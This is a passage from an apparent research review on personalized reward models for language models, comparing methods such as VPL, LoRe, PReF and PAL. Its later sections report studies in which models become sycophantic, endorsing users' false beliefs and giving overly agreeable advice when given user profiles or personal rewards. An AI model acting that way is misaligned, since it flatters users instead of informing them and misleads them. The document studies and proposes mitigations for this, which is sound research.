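Kim and Kim begin their fix by creating a mirrored copy of each user, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in every comparison. If z describes preferences, it should change when they are all reversed. In a run on simple data where VPL worked, the encoder gave the user and the mirrored user means of roughly opposite sign, with about the same variance. In a collapsed run, it gave both the same mean and variance.

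The repair makes this mirror pattern part of the training objective. It adds a penalty

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where μ is the mean, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and cos measures whether two vectors point the same way. The part involving μ is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point in the same direction. The part involving ℓ, which the constant η scales down, keeps the two variances similar.

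Two changes to the network complete the method. The first reshapes the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution that can have several clusters. It uses the difference between the encoder's outputs for the real and mirrored users to shift z, and the average of those outputs to stretch z. The second adjusts z's influence on the reward according to how informative z is.

The full method scored 61.6% on the four-type data and kept z active at every penalty strength in the collapse tests. Adding the mirror penalty alone to VPL raised the score only to 57.6%, so the flexible distribution matters a lot. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the method with both network changes scored 62.1% without the penalty and 62.2% with it. Both results still relied on the mirrored users, because the reshaping depends on them. When users supplied only two to four comparisons instead of up to eight, the advantage over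 a single reward fell to about one point (58.1% against 56.9%).

Kim and Kim's scores with two types of user are very different from those Poddar and colleagues reported. A single reward scored 62.3% instead of 49.8%, VPL scored 62.4% instead of 74.8%, and the repaired method reached only 63.3%. Both papers call the dataset UF-P-2, but the contents differ. Poddar and colleagues kept about 4,000 disputed pairs per type, while Kim and Kim trained on 55,636 samples, or 27,818 per type if they split them evenly. Their four-type dataset is exactly twice as large, so an even split again gives 27,818 per type. Keeping only disputed pairs would normally give different numbers per type for two and four types, as it did for Poddar and colleagues (about 4,000 and 7,500). Kim and Kim's data therefore almost certainly include many pairs on which the types agree, which a single reward can predict correctly.

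This explains the single reward's higher score but not VPL's failure to improve on it, because the disputed pairs in the data still leave room for personalization. Two other differences may matter. First, Poddar and colleagues removed questions on which both types agree from the two-type data, and such questions give the encoder no information about who is answering. Second, they set κ to zero for UltraFeedback, which turns off the KL penalty, whereas Kim and Kim used small positive values. Neither paper separates these effects.

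Collapse isn't the whole explanation either, because a latent variable can vary between users without improving predictions much. In the two-type run that gave 62.4%, 88% of the numbers in z varied between users, yet the predictions were hardly better than with a single reward.

### Building each reward from shared components

A simpler approach drops the encoder and writes each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few components that everyone shares:

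r_u(y) = w_u1 φ₁(y) + w_u2 φ₂(y) + … + w_uB φ_B(y)

The components φ are learned scores for a response y, and the weights w belong to user u. LoRe, a method by Bose and colleagues, fits both to comparisons from many users. For a new user, it freezes the components and fits only that user's B weights, which takes far less data than fitting a whole reward model. Researchers call such rewards low-rank because they all combine the same few components.

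In the running example, let φ₁ be the majority's reward and φ₂ the minority's. A user who weights them equally assigns a reward of 1 to the detailed answer, 1 to the short answer and 1.4 to the compromise. This user likes the compromise best, although neither group does, so the method can represent preferences that a division into two groups would miss. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each user's reward is a weighted average of the components.

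*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but allows any weights. Training is difficult because the weights and components multiply each other, which creates many poor local solutions, including some in which the user weights carry no information. The paper's method, PReF, therefore starts from a rough factorization of the table of users' choices, then refines it while penalizing large weights. The solution is still not unique, because transforming the components and applying the reverse transformation to the weights leaves every reward unchanged. A component therefore need not correspond to anything recognizable, such as humour or brevity.

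With the components fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression. PReF chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights, and it can generate a pair of responses for the user to compare. After 10 to 20 answers, it steers the language model's output towards the user's reward without retraining the model. In a human evaluation, the personalized responses beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

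*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents responses and users as points in a learned space. A response's reward falls with its squared distance from the user's ideal point. This suits preferences for something between two extremes, such as answers that are neither too long nor too short. Each ideal point is a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes, so a new user again needs only a few weights. A second version of PAL replaces distance with similarity, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula.

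Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, with a majority that prefers longer summaries and a minority that prefers shorter ones. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL was 91.6% accurate on new users, close to its 92.8% on users in the training data. An earlier personalized form of DPO scored 91% on training users but only about 55% on new ones. The task is easy for PAL because a single fact about each user determines all their choices.

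All three methods depend on recovering good components from the training users. Suppose the true components are detail and warmth, and every training user gives detail twice as much weight as warmth. Their choices then reveal only the combination 2 × detail + warmth. Many pairs of components would fit those choices equally well, and a new user who cares only about warmth might get the wrong answers.

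*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalizes this idea by requiring users' weights to span the directions in which an error in the components could change someone's best response. Weights that vary in every direction meet this condition, though that requires at least as many users as components. Kang measures regret, the reward users lose when the system's top-ranked response isn't their true favourite. When the condition holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting its model and favouring high-scoring responses has bounded total regret, however long it runs. Otherwise, according to Kang's theorem, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

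However, the theorems' other assumptions already guarantee diversity, which undermines the claim that it is necessary. They require that every user's best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, and that the set of possible models is compact (roughly, bounded and including its own limits). For the diversity condition to fail under these assumptions, some wrong model would have to give all users almost exactly their true rewards and still rank a different response first for some of them. The fixed margin rules that out once the rewards are close enough, so the lower bound never applies. Kang's theorem for a fixed dataset is consistent with this, since it proves fast learning without assuming diversity.

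The theorems also cover only a fixed set of users who all contribute data, not people who arrive later. In the example of detail and warmth, a model that learns only the combination serves the original users well. Diversity matters for later users who weight the two differently.

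## Results with real users, and the risks of sycophancy and fragmentation

Most of the results so far come from simulated users who follow fixed rules, so they may not carry over to real people.

### Personal rewards against a global one

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared VPL, LoRe, PReF and PAL with a global reward model. Each method learned from one set of users, adapted to new users using some of their choices, and had to predict the rest.

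The hardest test used PRISM, a dataset of comparisons by real people with varied views. It had 1,232 training users with about 22 comparisons each, and 139 new users with about 15 each. The second dataset compared summaries, and each user had one of two simple style preferences. It had only 10 training users, but about 2,100 comparisons for each, and 31 new users with 100 each. The table shows reward-model accuracy (%) on new users.

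| Reward model | PRISM, one comparison per user | PRISM, all test comparisons | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 77.9 | 64.5 | 73.7 |
| PReF | 74.3 | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| PAL | 70.7 | 62.5 | 87.0 |
| VPL | 68.4 | 60.3 | 68.7 |
| LoRe | 66.0 | 56.5 | 82.6 |
| Separate small network per user | 52.8 | 49.7 | 76.8 |

In the first column, which is the paper's headline PRISM result, the global model scored 77.9% and the personal models scored between 52.8% and 74.3%. Those figures come from 139 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. In the second column, which is more reliable, the global model still came first but led PReF by only 1.8 points.

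People in PRISM may still want different things. A personal reward model that found no differences between users could reproduce the global ranking and score about the same. The lower scores suggest that the methods fitted chance patterns in a few answers rather than lasting preferences, or learned the shared preferences less well.

On the summaries, PAL and LoRe clearly beat the global model. The preferences were simpler, but the methods also had about seven times as many comparisons from each new user and nearly a hundred times as many from each training user. We can't tell from this experiment how much each difference helped.

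### From predicting choices to writing answers

Training a policy for every user would be very expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used the rewards to steer a fixed language model as it generated text. At each step, the system takes the most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a multiple of the user's reward to each token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. The researchers then measured policy accuracy, which is how often this combined score, summed over a whole response, was higher for the response the user preferred.

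Reward-model accuracy predicted policy accuracy poorly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on the summaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. One likely reason is that the reward models were trained on complete responses, while steering requires them to score unfinished ones.

LoRe did well on the summaries here too, with a policy accuracy of 81% compared with about 60% for the global reward. On PRISM, VPL did slightly better than the global reward with the two smaller language models and slightly worse with the two larger ones.

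Policy accuracy still concerns existing responses. To test new writing, Rezk and colleagues had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. The measure was ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

- 45.5 with no steering or examples
- 46.0 with the global reward
- 46.0 with LoRe, the best personal reward
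- 47.4 with random examples of the researcher's preferences in the prompt
- 48.9 with examples retrieved for their similarity to the new abstract

In-context learning, which uses such examples instead of training, therefore beat every reward, and the best personal reward only tied with the global one. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, however, LoRe beat retrieved examples by 41.4 to 40.0. Small models seem to make less use of examples.

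The title test also showed that accuracy can be misleading. A variant of LoRe with a different training schedule predicted 85% of choices, against 66% for the standard version, but its titles scored only 41.1. The global reward model rated the titles it had steered above unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was only half a point higher.

Some of the advantage of retrieved examples may come from matching the new paper's topic rather than the researcher's taste. Researchers often write several papers on one subject, so their earlier titles contain words that also fit the next one. Random examples helped too, but less. Word overlap is also only a rough measure of whether someone would like a title.

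There are other reasons these results may not apply to personal rewards in general. The reward models had at most 0.5 billion parameters. The study used them to steer generation word by word, which demands more of a reward model than retraining a policy with it, and did not test retraining. Rezk and colleagues also reimplemented the methods and changed some of them. For instance, they adapted PReF, which originally scored pairs of responses, to score one response at a time. They say that some released code did not reproduce its published results, so the original papers' higher numbers aren't necessarily reliable either.

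*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which general quality is less of a clue to which response the user prefers. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of criteria for what that user wanted from a response. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and one that avoided meeting them. Human raters gave the two responses very different scores on the user's criteria (about 4.9 against 1.5 out of 5) but much closer scores on helpfulness (4.9 against 4.4).

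The best reward model scored 75.9% in any of the three subject areas, whereas Gemini 3 Flash scored 98–99% when it had the user's list. That reward model had no information about the user, so its score measures how often general good sense picks the right response. The gap shows how much knowing the user could improve accuracy. Adding users' raw histories to the prompt made off-the-shelf reward models less accurate, but accuracy recovered when a second model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted.

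Ma and colleagues also trained versions of VPL and PAL that used a written profile of each user instead of past choices, because each user had asked only one question. VPL beat an ordinary reward model given the same profiles by 2 to 10 points when the base model was Llama 3.1 8B, but lost to it by 11 to 14 points when the base was Llama 3.2 3B. The base model can evidently matter more than the method.

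The benchmark is presented as a good predictor of how useful a reward model will be in practice, but the evidence is thin. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 when the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it was used to train a policy. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both tests.

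### How a personal reward could favour agreement

Predicting a user's choices more accurately isn't always desirable. If people tend to choose responses that agree with them, an accurate personalized reward model will score agreement highly, and a policy trained on it may become sycophantic.

Suppose half of all users hold a false belief. Everyone values an accurate answer at 1, and everyone values an answer that supports their own view at 2. For those who hold the false belief, an answer that endorses it is worth 2 and a correction is worth 1. For everyone else, the correction is worth 3 and the endorsement 0. In the pooled data, the chance of preferring the correction is

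0.5 × σ(−1) + 0.5 × σ(3) ≈ 0.61,

so a global reward model scores the correction 0.45 higher. A personal reward for someone with the false belief scores the endorsement 1 higher. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 1, this person gets a correction 61% of the time from the global policy and 27% of the time from the personal one.

Pooling helps here because opposite opinions partly cancel out. It stops helping once about two-thirds of users hold the false belief, since the global reward then favours endorsing that belief for everyone. Pooling also doesn't cancel a shared preference for responses that agree with whoever is asking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that this preference can favour agreement with people on both sides of the same issue, so balancing the opinions in the data won't remove it.

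They prove that, when training pressure is weak, optimizing a reward increases agreement with a false belief if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Public reward models, which are not personalized, had this bias on roughly 30–40% of test prompts containing a user's mistake. As the number of candidate responses grew, choosing the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. A global reward is therefore already sycophantic some of the time, but this doesn't show whether a personal one would be worse.

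Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because raters who share the prompt's mistake will favour responses that repeat it. A personal reward learned from someone's everyday use would be based on that person's ratings of responses to their own prompts.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's choices favour agreement in three large preference datasets. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable response in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one crowdworker dataset, 8.6 in votes by users of Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing models), and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries.

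Much of this preference was for agreement with correct claims. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These averages weaken the idea that everyone rewards flattery, but a personal reward would still reflect the preferences of someone who likes agreement much more than average.

The same researchers ran a training experiment that comes closer to testing the mechanism. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from an AI judge instructed to emphasize a value such as supportiveness or empathy, then repeated the training with a judge instructed to favour the opposite. For all 20 values, emphasizing the value produced more inappropriate agreement, where the user needed correction or at least a caveat. The average difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000.

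This is evidence that a slant in a trained reward passes into the policy. But the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved agreement in both directions. The rewards also came from written instructions, not from any user's choices.

### Profiles and memory in the prompt

The other evidence on personalization and sycophancy comes from studies that put information about the user in the model's prompt, without changing its weights or rewards. These studies show what models do with personal information, but they don't directly test whether training on one person's choices produces sycophancy.

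In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a synthetic user, followed by a message written to get the model to agree with that user. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the effect depends on what the profile contains.

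Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US college students, who made 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave this context to several models and asked for personal advice. A memory profile summarizing the user raised overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from long context rather than personalization.

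Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects in 13 models. The models' average score for resisting sycophancy fell from 87 out of 100 without a profile to 31 with one. For part of this score, an AI judge measured how far a response had moved from a general one towards the user's preferences. This measure will count some sensible tailoring as sycophancy, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

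In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that some effects of personalization depend on the model's role. They gave nine models randomly generated user personas and had an AI judge compare each response with one written without a persona. For personal advice, the judge picked the personalized response as more accepting of the user's framing only 27% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The personalized responses challenged users more, often by pointing to the users' traits. Moral judgements showed no consistent change (51%). In debates, the judge found the personalized response more open to a user's objection 73% of the time. Personalized responses were also warmer and more hedged in both advice and moral judgement.

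The results on advice may differ because Kelley and Riedl chose personas at random, from traits such as age, education and personality. These traits contain little about what the user believes on the question, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote their messages to fit each persona. This can't fully explain the difference, since random personas still made models yield more in debate. That suggests developers should test a personalized model in each role it will play.

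A personal reward might produce more or less sycophancy than a profile. A model can ignore a profile when a question calls for a factual correction, but a policy trained to maximize a personal reward cannot ignore that reward if it favours agreement. However, a reward learned only from comparisons of length and tone would contain little information about the user's opinions.

### Fragmentation and the limits of personalization

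Personalized models that keep telling people what they already think could affect society as well as individuals. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) draws on experience with social media feeds and recommender systems to warn that people could end up in separate information bubbles, making society more polarized.

Their argument includes a feedback loop, which arises because people can rate only the responses they see. If early ratings steer a model towards familiar views, later ratings cover a narrower range, and the model gets fewer chances to learn that the user would have valued something else. Systems with little data on someone may also fill the gaps with data from similar users, which Kirk and colleagues criticize as a form of profiling. LoRe and PAL depend on this kind of data sharing, since they build each new user's reward from components learned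 from other people.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward isn't neutral either. They call ordinary RLHF a "tyranny of the crowdworker" because it typically fits a model to fewer than 100 people, many of them in the US. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data. A shared model gives everyone the same information, including any slant toward the views of the small group it was fitted to.

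Evidence on fragmentation is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues asked the same 13 models for advice on open-ended questions and measured the share of options useful to a given user that appeared in the responses. The average fell from 81% without a user profile to 43% with one. The omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and health, and tended to follow social stereotypes. However, the paper's regression on a smaller sample gives a drop of only about 5.5 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

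Jain and colleagues had participants rate how closely explanations about politics matched their own views. The ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale, and only when the model had correctly inferred those views. Jain and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who used language models to look up political topics searched more selectively. None of this measures whether a population with personalized models loses common ground. Measuring that would require following people over time and comparing their knowledge and beliefs with those of people who use a shared model.

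Kirk and colleagues would allow personalization within three tiers of limits. National or international rules would set restrictions that nobody could change, each provider could add its own, and users could adjust whatever remained. They also distinguish personalizing style, such as length and formality, from personalizing values or ideology. Most worries about sycophancy and fragmentation concern values, so a cautious provider could let users adjust style freely and restrict the rest.

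Such a limit is easy to apply when users declare their preferences, as in Personalized Soups, because the developer decides which preferences to offer. It is harder to apply when the reward is inferred from users' choices, because the numbers in a latent variable have no assigned meanings. One of them could combine a taste for short answers with a political opinion. The developer could restrict the comparisons to differences of style, but people who prefer the same style may also tend to share opinions.

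Another option is to limit the behaviour directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to a policy that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses one:

λ = max(0, β log(m_agree / m_correct))

Here m_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m_correct is the same average over its corrections. The original derivation is for an ordinary reward, but it works for any fixed reward, including a personal one. In the false-belief example, λ is 1, which exactly cancels the personal reward's preference for endorsement. The policy then corrects the user half the time, as the starting model did.

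The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a response endorses a belief through emphasis or omission. Someone also has to decide which beliefs count as false. This decision is easy for arithmetic, but making it on contested moral and political questions would give the provider or the government a good deal of power over what a personalized model may say.
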